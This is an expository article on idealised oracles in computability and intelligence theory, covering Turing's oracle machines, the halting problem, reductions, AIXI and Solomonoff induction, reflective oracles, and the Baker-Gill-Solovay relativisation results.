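# Idealised oracles in the theory of intelligence: what assuming one does and does not establish

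## What an oracle is in the theory of computation

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imagined device that answers any question of a fixed kind, correctly and in one step. Whoever imagines the device chooses the kind of question. An ordinary program might be able to answer it slowly, or no program might be able to answer it at all, and the definition is silent on where the answers come from. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939, and logicians have used it ever since to compare unsolvable problems with one another. Theorists of intelligence took it over from them. ("Oracle AI", meaning an AI system that only answers questions, is a different use of the word, since such a system is an ordinary program.)

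### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, and fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. For every program in a modern programming language, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing, so logicians use "program" and "Turing machine" more or less interchangeably. A problem is computable if some Turing machine always finishes with the right answer. Because the table of rules is finite, it can be written as a string of symbols and given to another machine as input, which lets programs examine and run other programs.

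The halting problem is to find a general method for determining, given any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Simply running the program can confirm that it stops, but not that it never will. If it is still going after a million steps, it may run for ever or it may stop at the next step. Some endless runs are easy to spot. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that a machine that returns to exactly the same configuration has entered a repeating loop, and an observer can recognise this when it happens. The difficult cases are programs that run for ever without repeating a configuration, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist.

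No Turing machine solves the halting problem. If a program H did solve it, we could build a second program, Q, that contains H. Q takes the text of any program p as input and uses H to determine whether p would stop if given its own text. If H's answer is yes, Q loops forever; if the answer is no, Q stops. When Q is run on its own text, it therefore loops if H's answer is that Q stops, and stops if H's answer is that Q loops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists. The proof assumes nothing about how H works except that it is a program, which it must be for Q to contain it.

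Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the term "halting problem" nor the proof above in it. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since he developed all the tools the proof needs and proved a closely related result. His machines had no provision for stopping. They were meant to print the binary digits of a real number for ever, and he proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given machine is "circle-free", meaning that it prints infinitely many digits. This problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, and it is the one that Turing's 1939 oracle solves.

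### Turing's oracle of 1939

Turing introduced oracles in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, a paper about the incompleteness of formal systems. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a machine could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of these statements as an axiom gives a stronger system, but that system is also incomplete, and the step can be repeated. Turing asked how close to completeness such a sequence of systems could come. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, writes that the answers were equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing, and that hardly anyone but logicians knows the paper. The oracle takes up little more than a page of it. Soare (2008), in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, calls that page one of the most important and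 most obscure parts of computability theory.

Turing introduced the oracle only to find an example of a problem that is not number-theoretic. He called a statement number-theoretic if it claims that some simply calculable function takes the value zero for infinitely many whole numbers. The class is wide enough that he could show that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the primes, can take this form, and he remarked that Fermat's last theorem can too. He also showed that every statement in the class is equivalent to the claim that some particular machine is circle-free. To find a problem outside the class, he supposed that some unspecified means, "a kind of oracle as it were", could solve every problem in it, and then looked for a problem that this would leave unsolved. He said nothing about the nature of the oracle except that it cannot be a machine. This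 follows from his 1936 result, since a machine that answered all these questions would decide circle-freeness.

An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can query an oracle while it runs. In Turing's version, the machine follows its table of rules except in one internal state, which he labelled o and for which the table has no entry. When the machine enters o, the symbols it has marked off on its tape form the question, and it moves to one state if the oracle's answer is yes and to another if it is no. The machine then goes back to following its table, and it may return to o any number of times.

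Soare prefers an equivalent picture, in which a second, read-only tape already holds the answers to all possible questions as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A halting oracle, used to find out whether a given ordinary program ever stops, is then just one such sequence, with a 1 in the position of each program that stops and a 0 in the position of each that does not. In classical mathematics this sequence is as definite as the digits of π, but no program can print it.

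Besides the mathematical reading, the article *Alan Turing* mentions a psychological one, in which the oracle is related to the "intuition" by which a person sees that one of Gödel's unprovable sentences is true. Neither the passage that introduces oracle machines nor the mathematics depends on the psychological reading.

### Reduction

Turing never returned to oracle machines, as he moved on to war work and then to building computers. In 1944 the American logician Emil Post made the idea into a tool for reducing one problem to another. Problem A reduces to problem B if some machine with an oracle for B solves A. In a passage Soare quotes at length, Post describes a machine that occasionally produces a question about B and would reach the right conclusion about A if it were given the correct answer each time. A computation that finishes can include only finitely many questions, so it uses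 only a finite part of the oracle's information.

A simple example from Hamkins and Nenu is the printing problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever print the symbol 0. A halting oracle can solve it if we alter the program to stop as soon as it prints a 0, and never otherwise, then ask the oracle whether the altered program stops. Conversely, an oracle for the printing problem can solve the halting problem if we alter the program to print a special symbol just before stopping, and at no other time, then ask whether it ever prints that symbol. Each problem reduces to the other, so they are equally hard.

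A reduction of A to B turns any method for solving B into a method for solving A. It follows that if A has no method, B has none either, and most proofs of unsolvability after the first rely on this. In 1936 Turing reduced the printing problem to the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert's request for a mechanical test of whether a logical formula is provable, to show that no such test exists. These uses of reduction do not require anyone to have an oracle, because "A is solvable given B" can be a theorem even when neither problem is solvable.

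### What a halting oracle can settle

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on in turn, trying every pair of smaller primes, and stop if it finds an even number that no pair adds up to. Each check is finite, so the program stops if and only if the conjecture is false. A single query to a halting oracle about this program therefore decides the conjecture.

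The answer to any one fixed yes-or-no question is computable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. The oracle provides a method for finding the correct program, and the same method works for every conjecture of this form.

An oracle that returns one bit per query can still give longer answers through repeated queries. To get a proof of a conjecture and not just a verdict, one can write a program that searches through all the proofs in some formal system until it finds a proof of the conjecture, then stops if the i-th binary digit of that proof is 1 and loops forever if it is 0. Asking the oracle whether the program stops for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the proof digit by digit. If the conjecture is true but the system cannot prove it, this method gives no proof, though the original query still returns the right verdict.

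A questioner can find a program's exact halting time in a similar way. If a program stops at step 1,000 and the questioner does not know this, a first query establishes that it stops at all. For any number n, the questioner can then write a modified program that runs the original for n steps, stops if the original has stopped by then, and otherwise loops for ever. Asking the oracle whether the modified program stops is equivalent to asking whether the original stops within n steps. The questioner asks this for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The answers are no up to 512 and yes at 1,024, which takes 11 of these queries. The halting time must then lie between 513 and 1,024, a range of 512 values, and halving the range with each further query finds it in 9 more.

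An ordinary program could answer any of these later queries by running the original program for n steps. Only the first query is beyond what any program can answer in general. The other 20 save a lot of time. A program that halts at step one billion needs only 60 such queries, because their number grows with the number of digits in the halting time rather than with the time itself.

### The ladder of harder problems

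A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program stops, but no machine that uses the oracle can decide whether any given machine with the same oracle stops. The earlier proof applies almost word for word. Suppose that a machine H with a halting oracle could decide this. We could then build a machine Q, with the same oracle, that uses H to check whether a given machine stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite of what H outputs. When Q runs on its own text, it stops exactly when H outputs that it does not, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right. Turing made this argument in 1939 in terms of circle-freeness, extending his diagonal proof of 1936 to machines with an oracle, and that gave him his problem outside the number-theoretic class.

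The new problem is harder than the old one, not just different, because anything that decides the new problem also decides the old one: an ordinary program is an oracle machine that never consults its oracle. Machines with an oracle for the new problem have their own halting problem, and this continues without end. The Turing jump is the step from a problem to the halting problem for machines with an oracle for that problem. Logicians write 0′ for the ordinary halting problem, 0″ for the next one, and so on.

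Sorting questions about whole numbers by their logical form gives the same ladder, called the arithmetical hierarchy. "This program stops" means that *there is* a step at which it stops. "This machine is circle-free" means that *for every* number n *there is* a step by which the machine has printed n digits. The hierarchy ranks a statement by how many times it switches between "there is" and "for every" before it reaches something that a finite calculation can check. Post proved that the two ladders match, with each further switch requiring one more jump.

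| Form of the question | Example | Oracle that answers all questions of this form |
|---|---|---|
| A finite check | Is 1,001 prime? | None needed |
| "There is…" or "for every…" | Does this program stop? Is Goldbach's conjecture true? | Halting oracle (0′) |
| "For every… there is…", or the reverse order | Is this machine circle-free? Are there infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2)? | Turing's oracle of 1939 (0″) |
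| Three such phrases in alternation | Does this program stop on all but finitely many inputs? | The next jump (0‴) |

Twin primes illustrate a limit of halting oracles. For any number n, one query settles whether there is a pair of twin primes beyond n. But learning by this method that there are infinitely many pairs would require a query for every n. A machine could make these queries in turn and stop at the first "no". Whether that machine ever stops is a question about an oracle machine, which is one level above the questions the halting oracle answers.

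All of this depends on the oracle's not being a program, as an argument in Turing's 1936 paper shows. Turing proved that if some program decided the printing problem, then some program would also decide circle-freeness. In Hamkins and Nenu's reconstruction, a program q uses the supposed method for the printing problem to check, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether a given machine ever prints more than k zeros, and q prints a 0 as soon as the answer is no. The method is then applied to q itself. If q never prints a 0, the machine prints infinitely many. Applying the method to q is legitimate only because q, with the method inside it, is an ordinary program. If an oracle replaces the method, q becomes an oracle machine, and the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. So a program for the halting problem, if there could be one, would make every problem higher in the hierarchy decidable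 too, whereas those problems remain undecidable even with an oracle for the halting problem.

### Limit computability

Some problems that no program can solve outright can be solved by a program that is allowed to revise its answer. A problem is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if no one can tell when it has settled. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. The guessing program runs the given program, guesses "never stops" at each step, and switches to "stops" if the given program stops. The guess changes at most once and the final guess is always right, but someone who sees "never stops" can't know whether that guess is final.

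The limit computable problems are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can solve, which logicians call the limit lemma. One direction is easy to prove. Given a program whose guesses eventually settle on the correct answer, the machine can write a second program that watches the guesses after stage s and halts if they change. It asks the oracle whether this second program halts for s = 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, until the oracle answers "no". Because the guesses settle, this happens eventually, and the guess at that stage is correct.

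For the other half, we start with a machine that solves a problem using a halting oracle. At stage s, we replace the oracle with an approximation that runs the program in question for s steps and answers "no" if it has not stopped by then. We run the machine for s steps with these answers and record its output as the guess for stage s, or an arbitrary guess if it has not finished. With the real oracle, the machine makes only finitely many queries on any given input. Once s is large enough, the approximation answers all of them correctly and the machine has time to finish, so every guess from then on is correct.

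Circle-freeness lies beyond this. No program, however often it revises its guesses, settles on the right answer for every machine.

### Oracles in theories of intelligence

Theories of intelligence use the idea of an oracle in three ways. The first is to define an ideal. Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that weighs all programs and favours the shorter ones, and AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent built on similar prediction. Both are uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out their reasoning exactly.

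Another reason to assume an oracle is to isolate a difficulty, as Turing did in 1939. The theorist assumes that one class of problems is solved and sees what remains unsolved. For example, a theorist studying how agents should reason about each other may grant them unlimited computing power, and then find that an ordinary halting oracle doesn't help with questions about agents that consult it.

Oracles and the halting problem are also used to support claims about limits, but the conclusions may not follow from the mathematics. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects one such argument, that a mind cut off from outside information could never improve itself. The argument starts from the theorem that a program that solves the halting problem for all machines up to a certain size must itself be about that complex, where complexity means the length of the shortest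 program that produces a thing. A closed system cannot raise its own complexity in this sense, so the argument concludes that it cannot get better at mathematics. Yudkowsky calls this inference a non sequitur. The theorem limits what a program of a given complexity can do, but it does not imply that any program comes near that limit, or that adding complexity adds ability, since taking in random bits would also raise a mind's complexity.

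## Whether assuming an oracle makes an argument invalid

No program can do what a halting oracle does, so a proof that assumes one can seem to start from a falsehood. Cole Wyeth, who researches AIXI, met this objection after publishing an essay that answered the usual criticisms of the model. A commenter said Wyeth had made too little of AIXI's uncomputability, which the commenter believed puts the same contradiction as in Gödel's theorem into every proof that relies on AIXI. The commenter added that proofs about computable approximations of AIXI would avoid the contradiction, but each would hold only for its own approximation, and extending a result to another approximation would take further theorems.

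Wyeth called this a good point and said he should add a section on it, but he did not see why the contradiction should be Gödel's. He guessed that the commenter had in mind diagonal arguments, which construct something that does the opposite of whatever an assumed method predicts it will do. Gödel's proof and the usual proof that AIXI is uncomputable both use this technique. Wyeth was unsure how far the similarity went.

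The remark about further theorems is correct. The charge of contradiction is mistaken about AIXI, although some oracle assumptions are contradictory. Academics have also made this charge. Karl Svozil (1998) and P. Cotogno (2003) argued that imagined machines able to solve the halting problem must fail on strictly logical grounds, and Ord and Kieu reply to them in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*.

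### Existence, computability and physical realisation

"There is no halting oracle" can mean that no function gives the right answer for every program, that no program computes such a function, or that nobody could build a device to deliver its values. The halting theorem establishes only the second of these claims.

The halting function is the sequence of 0s and 1s that a halting oracle holds, recording whether each program stops. In classical logic every program either stops or does not, so the function gives each program exactly one value. The halting theorem in its usual form is that no program computes this function.

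Ord and Kieu make the same point about the closely related diagonal function, which equals 0 for each program that runs for ever when given its own text as input and has no value for the others. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are enough to define the function and to prove that it exists, that it equals 0 infinitely often and that no Turing machine computes it. For some programs, the axioms do not settle whether the function has a value. Ord and Kieu see this as a limit on what we can currently prove rather than a defect in the definition.

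They also offer a more familiar comparison, using programs in which every loop runs a fixed number of times, set before the loop begins. Such programs always finish, and the functions they compute are the primitive recursive functions. We can list these programs and define h(n) as one more than the output of the n-th program on the input n. For every n, h differs from the n-th program's function at n, so no program on the list computes h. But h is not paradoxical, because an ordinary program can compute it by finding the n-th restricted program, running it on n and adding one. A diagonal argument shows that a function lies outside a class, but not whether something outside the class can compute it.

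Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, a paper on the philosophy of computability, distinguishes knowing the answers to a problem from having an algorithm for them. His example is the problem of deciding which logical formulas are valid, which is undecidable, like the halting problem. A deity might be able to tell us whether any given formula is valid, but even the deity could not be following an algorithm, because none exists.

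Whether anyone could build such a device is a question for physics. An accelerating Turing machine, one of the imagined machines that Ord and Kieu defend, takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its next, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within one second. To find out whether a program stops, the machine simulates it and marks a special square if it does. An operator checks the square when the second is up. The description is consistent, so an objection that it is absurd would have to appeal to the physics of moving parts and signals. In *Hypercomputer*, Yudkowsky (2016) thinks it exceptionally unlikely that the physical universe contains such a machine. He treats the word "hypercomputer" as a label that lets us ask what would follow if we had one.

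Like the halting function, AIXI is a definite function. It maps histories to actions once we fix a universal machine to run the candidate programs and a rule for breaking ties. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves upper and lower bounds on its place in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the oracles they require. A proof about AIXI can use this function just as a proof in geometry uses a perfect circle.

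The commenter's charge would be right in a different kind of mathematics. *Exploring mathematical objects from custom-tailored mathematical universes* (Blechschmidt, 2022) describes toposes, which are alternative mathematical universes with their own standards of truth. In the effective topos, a statement is true only if it has a computable witness, and every function on the whole numbers is computable. A witness for "every program either stops or does not" would be a program that determines which, and no such program exists. The definition of the halting function relies on that statement, so it fails there, and anyone who assumed the function existed would contradict themselves. But working in the effective topos is very restrictive. Every function on the real numbers is continuous there, so even the function that returns the sign of a number is not defined on all of them. The published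 theorems about Solomonoff induction and AIXI belong to classical mathematics, where assuming the halting function creates no contradiction.

### When the assumption does contradict itself

An argument can contradict itself by assuming an oracle and then treating it as an ordinary program. For example, a theorist might define an agent with a halting oracle and later place it in a world where ordinary programs run copies of it. Those programs would then solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can do. In his essay, Wyeth points out a mistake of this type in a thought experiment about an adversary who reads AIXI's source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no source code to read.

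The other way does not involve computability. Suppose that, for every machine that consults an oracle O and is sure to finish with a 0 or a 1, O gives a fixed and correct answer to the question "Does this machine output 1?" The following steps show that O cannot exist.

1. We write a machine L that can consult O and has a copy of its own text. This is legitimate, because Kleene proved that a program can always obtain its own text.
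2. L puts a single question to O: "Does L output 1?"
3. If O's answer is yes, L outputs 0 and stops. If the answer is no, L outputs 1 and stops.
4. L finishes whichever answer it gets, so it is one of the machines about which O must be right.
5. If O's answer is yes, L outputs 0, and the answer is wrong.
6. If O's answer is no, L outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again.

L calls O without containing it, so the argument never uses the assumption that O is a program. It therefore rules out more than the halting theorem does, because it shows that no function, computable or not, fits the description of O. That description sets a condition on O's answers rather than defining O, and nothing meets the condition because L's output depends on those answers. A halting oracle avoids this problem because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the oracle.

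*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) treats L as a version of the liar paradox and avoids the paradox by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. For a machine like L, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) rules out every answer except "yes" with probability one half. The definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) allows randomness only at the boundary between yes and no. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that the randomness removes enough information that such an oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle.

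For imagined machines in general, Ord and Kieu give a test. They list seven properties that no class of machines can have together:

- every machine in the class has a code that can serve as an input;
- the class can recognise these codes;
- it can determine whether a machine runs for ever on its own code;
- it can work out the result if the machine stops;
- it can turn any output into a different one;
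- it can choose between steps according to a condition;
- it can chain one computation to another.

No class can have all seven, because it could then build a machine that differs from every machine in the class, including itself. Turing machines cannot in general tell whether another Turing machine runs for ever. Accelerating machines can mark their special square only once and never erase it, so they cannot in general pass the result of one infinite computation to another, and a machine cannot reverse its own verdict. If we add accelerating machines as oracles to ordinary ones, the combined machines can chain infinite computations but can no longer solve their own halting problem.

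The test also applies to theories of agents. No population can exist in which every agent can read every other agent's code, predict exactly what it will do and then do the opposite, however much computing power the agents have.

### Validity, soundness and conditional theorems

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that any agent with a halting oracle can decide Goldbach's conjecture, that a certain robot has a halting oracle, and that the robot can therefore decide Goldbach's conjecture. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is unsound because the robot has no halting oracle.

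In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an argument that assumes the impossible oracle O is valid whatever its conclusion. It is also worthless, because an equally valid argument leads from the same assumption to the opposite conclusion. Assuming either kind of oracle therefore does not make an argument invalid. It is more useful to ask whether the premise is consistent and, if so, whether anyone needs it to be true.

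People who assume an oracle in an argument often don't claim that one exists. For example, the theorem that an agent with a halting oracle can decide Goldbach's conjecture is a conditional, so it doesn't imply that there is such an agent. Its proof describes a procedure that uses the oracle's answers and shows that the result is right whenever those answers are right. The false premise about the robot enters only when someone asserts that the theorem's condition is met.

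What such a conditional means in ordinary English is a philosophical puzzle. Jenny compares two examples. "If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too" is true, because the halting problem reduces to the validity problem. "If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth (which sentences of arithmetic are true) would be decidable too" is false, because no such reduction exists. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, such a conditional is true if the "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like ours where the "if" part holds. But Jenny argues that no possible world contains an algorithm for the validity problem, so on this account both sentences are true because no possible world could be a counterexample. Every undecidable problem would then reduce to every other, making the theory of reductions trivial. He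 proposes admitting impossible worlds into the account.

Philosophers dispute this. Timothy Williamson defends the standard account for its theoretical virtues, and *The counterpossibles of science* critically examines Jenny's claim alongside similar claims about other sciences. The mathematician Timothy Chow objected to the premise that the Church–Turing thesis (that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm) holds in all possible worlds. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Jenny (2016) answers that he means possibility in the sense philosophers take from Saul Kripke, and that there are several arguments for the premise.

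The mathematics does not depend on how this question is settled. A reduction theorem can take the form "there is a machine which, given the sequence of correct answers about validity, produces the correct answers about halting". That sequence exists in classical mathematics, so the theorem assumes nothing impossible. Jenny may be right that the English conditional means something more, but the proof establishes the statement about the machine.

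### From impossible with an oracle to impossible without one

If no machine with a halting oracle can do a task, no ordinary program can do it either, because an ordinary program is an oracle machine that never uses its oracle. For example, no machine with a halting oracle can decide circle-freeness (whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits), so no ordinary program can. Similarly, no machine with an oracle for validity can decide arithmetical truth, so no ordinary program can do that either. A good way to prove a limit is therefore to grant a reasoner more power than any real reasoner could have and show that it still fails.

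The inference holds as long as the task stays the same and the machine can ignore the oracle. In theories of agents the task often changes, because the opponents receive the oracle too. Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. Suppose each can predict the other. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails, but the first predicts that too and chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to choose heads. Running the opponent's code does not help, because if both players do it, neither run ever ends.

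If only one player has a halting oracle, that player can predict any opponent that is an ordinary program and win every round. If both players have the oracle, the advantage disappears, because a halting oracle cannot in general predict a machine that consults a halting oracle. The result that even an agent with an oracle cannot always predict its opponents therefore applies to opponents that also have oracles. How an ordinary agent fares against ordinary opponents is a separate question with its own proof.

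Cryptography offers a case in which the conclusion would probably be false. In a public-key cipher, anyone may know the key that locks a message, and this key determines the secret key that unlocks it. A halting oracle would let an eavesdropper recover the secret key digit by digit, with the kind of query that extracts a proof from a search. If everyone had the oracle, such ciphers could keep no secrets. This does not show that they keep none now, because an eavesdropper without the oracle has to search for the key, and cryptographers believe that the search is hopelessly long for well-chosen keys.

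The condition that the machine may ignore the oracle can also fail if the agent's definition requires it to use its special power. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, observed that a perfectly rational machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. This limit applies to agents that must predict perfectly, not to players who guess well.

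### From possible with an oracle to possible

A proof that a task is possible with an oracle establishes only that conditional claim. One such task is to predict the digits of a binary sequence, one at a time, with only finitely many mistakes, whichever program generates the sequence. With a halting oracle, a simple method works. We list all programs and, before each guess, find the first one that prints the digits seen so far and at least one more. We guess the digit it prints after those. We need the oracle because a program may print the right digits and then run forever without printing another. Each wrong guess permanently eliminates a program, and the program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, so we make at most as many mistakes as there are programs above it in the list. Solomonoff induction has a much better bound, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*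 (2015) states as a multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence.

The task is impossible without the oracle. For any ordinary program that always produces a guess, we can write a second program that runs it on the digits so far and prints the opposite digit, so every guess is wrong. If the source of the sequence also has a halting oracle, it can use the same method to make every guess wrong for the predictor that has one.

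| Predictor | Source of the sequence | Only finitely many mistakes on every sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Ordinary program | Impossible |
| Machine with a halting oracle | Ordinary program | Possible |
| Machine with a halting oracle | Machine with a halting oracle | Impossible |

In other cases the oracle is only a convenience. For example, if we know that a program stops, we can find the exact step at which it stops without an oracle. We cannot tell from a proof that uses an oracle whether we could do without it.

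### From an uncomputable ideal to the impossibility of intelligent machines

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are uncomputable, but this does not show that no machine can be intelligent. It would show that only if intelligence required matching the ideal, and nobody requires that when calling people or animals intelligent. The mathematics supports Binmore's conclusion that perfect rationality is unattainable, but nothing stronger. Fallenstein and colleagues likewise call it unrealistic to assume a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who knows exactly what each action would lead to in each possible world. They also call this assumption a workable first approximation to real agents, on which much of statistics, economics and computer science rests.

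The prediction task shows where the argument goes wrong. For every ordinary predictor there is a computable sequence that defeats it, but no single computable sequence defeats them all, because the program that generates a sequence can serve as a perfect predictor of it. A machine can do well on the sequences it actually meets and still fail on one designed to defeat it. The same argument would show that human beings are not intelligent, unless they have some access to the uncomputable, which is a large claim that needs its own defence.

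A theorist may also use an oracle in a model for reasons unrelated to the powers of real agents. In Yudkowsky's example, agent X has a strong system for proving theorems and a weak hypercomputer, while agent Y has a weak proof system and a strong hypercomputer. Y can then predict X directly, and X can prove things about Y. The theorist wanted two agents that know each other in these different ways, and oracles make the relation exact enough for proofs. Yudkowsky says explicitly that using such a model does not imply that the relation itself requires impossible powers.

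### From what the ideal would do to what real systems will do

Some critics of AIXI argue that a real system modelled on it would let an anvil fall on its own computer. AIXI is defined as separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it, so it assigns no probability to its computation running on hardware that an anvil could crush. This description of AIXI is accurate, but a real system would be an approximation running on actual hardware. It might form accurate beliefs about that hardware and protect it as a means to future reward, or it might not. The critics' conclusion about real systems needs a proof that an approximation would behave as AIXI does here, and the anvil argument does not contain one.

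Sometimes the definition of an ideal does not settle what it would do. Solomonoff induction and AIXI both depend on a choice of universal machine, which determines each program's length and therefore its weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that for prediction this choice changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. AIXI is more sensitive, and for some badly chosen machines it takes the same action forever. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can correct its errors. But an agent that starts out convinced that every other action is disastrous never tries one, so it never gets the evidence that would correct that belief. A claim that AIXI would do X may therefore be true for one universal machine and false for another.

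We also can't assume that better approximations will eventually act as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable, so no program that keeps revising its guesses settles on AIXI's action in every situation. They also prove that a slightly weaker ideal, which accepts any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best, is limit computable. The commenter on Wyeth's essay was right that theorems are needed to transfer results, including from one approximation to another. Two programs that approximate AIXI may simplify it in different ways, and a proof about one does not cover the other.

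## Why a result proved with an oracle can fail without it

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems take to solve, and it has the most exact results on what an oracle changes. In the theory of what machines can compute at all, most theorems still hold when an oracle is added, as the halting theorem does. But for many questions about what machines can compute quickly, one oracle makes the answer yes and another makes it no, so a result proved with an oracle may be false without it. Cryptographers face this problem in practice, because they often prove a system secure with an oracle and then replace the oracle with an ordinary function.

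### P, NP and proofs that relativise

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, the variables in a logical formula with 20 variables can be set to true or false in 1,048,576 ways. Deciding whether any of these settings makes the formula true is a problem in NP because each setting is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one that works. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers expect that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

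We can also describe NP with a nondeterministic machine, whose table of rules may allow several next moves. It splits into branches, one for each possible proof, and accepts if any branch does.

A theorem or proof relativises if it remains correct when every machine in it has the same oracle. Lee, Liu and Okpara (2003), in *Relativizations. Baker-Gill-Solovay Theorem*, give the example of the space hierarchy theorem, which states that machines with substantially more memory can solve more problems. Its proof, like others of this kind, runs one machine inside another and then reverses its answer. If the inner machine queries an oracle, the outer machine sends the same query to its own oracle and returns the answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the inner machine gets from one step to the next, so it still holds when both machines have the oracle.

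### Two oracles with opposite answers

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, constructed one oracle, A, for which P equals NP when machines can use it, and another, B, for which the two differ. Both oracles are computable, so an ordinary program could replace either if speed did not matter.

We can take A to be one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Any problem that a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine can solve with A is also in PSPACE, because an ordinary program can try the machine's branches one after another, reusing the same memory, and can work out A's answers in polynomial memory as it goes. A deterministic polynomial-time machine with A can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating it into a single question for A. P therefore equals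 NP for machines with this oracle.

Baker and colleagues also give a version of A that answers whether a given nondeterministic machine, which can itself use A, accepts a given input in fewer than n steps. This self-reference does not produce the liar paradox that made the oracle O impossible. Each question must include a run of n zeros, so a machine that runs for fewer than n steps has time to write only shorter questions. Each answer therefore depends only on answers to shorter questions, and we can fill them in from the shortest up.

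The other oracle, B, is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, and a machine can query whether a particular string is in the set. The problem that separates P from NP is to decide, for a given length, whether B contains any string of that length. A nondeterministic machine solves it easily, because each branch guesses one string and makes one query. We build B in stages, and at each stage we ensure that one deterministic polynomial-time machine fails to solve the problem.

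Suppose the first machine takes at most n³ steps on an input of length n. There are 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20, and the machine has time to query at most 20³ = 8,000 of them, or less than 1 per cent.

1. We run the machine and answer "no" whenever it asks about a string of length 20.
2. If the machine concludes that B contains a string of length 20, we put none in.
3. If it concludes that B contains none, we put in one of the 1,040,576 or more strings that it did not check.
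4. We move on to the next machine, choosing a length so great that no earlier machine had time to write a string that long. Whatever we add later cannot change the earlier results.

The machine is wrong in either case. The same argument works for a machine with more time if we choose a greater length. If the machine may take n¹⁰ steps, length 59 is enough, because 2⁵⁹ is larger than 59¹⁰. Every polynomial-time machine fails at some length, so P and NP differ for machines with oracle B.

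This does not prove that P and NP differ without the oracle. The machine failed because it could learn about B only by querying one string at a time. A formula with 20 variables also has 1,048,576 possible settings, but the whole formula is part of the input, and a program might use its structure to rule out most of the settings without trying them. No one knows whether such a shortcut always exists, and the proof using B does not help answer that question.

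The nondeterministic machine also has far more access to B than the deterministic one. Across all its branches it can query every string of length 20, while the deterministic machine has time to query only 8,000. *Relativization*, a retrospective on this work by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, reports that Book, Long and Selman removed this inequality by limiting the nondeterministic machine to polynomially many queries across all its branches together. They showed that, under this limit, any oracle that separated P from NP would prove that they differ without an oracle too, but nobody has found such an oracle.

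### What the two oracles rule out

A relativising proof that P equals NP would also show that they are equal for machines with oracle B, which is false. A relativising proof that they differ would fail in the same way for machines with oracle A. So no relativising proof can settle the question. The lecture notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 28* explain that a successful proof cannot treat the simulation of a Turing machine as a black box, and has to establish something about what happens inside.

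Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonal arguments were unlikely to separate P from NP, and that no general method for simulating nondeterministic machines was likely to prove P and NP equal. They recommended studying specific, natural problems instead. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* reports that some people went further and speculated that the axioms of set theory might not settle such questions, an idea that most researchers later dropped. In 1984 John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had yet solved a problem with two conflicting relativisations, and that people generally took this as evidence that the solutions lay beyond the mathematics of the time.

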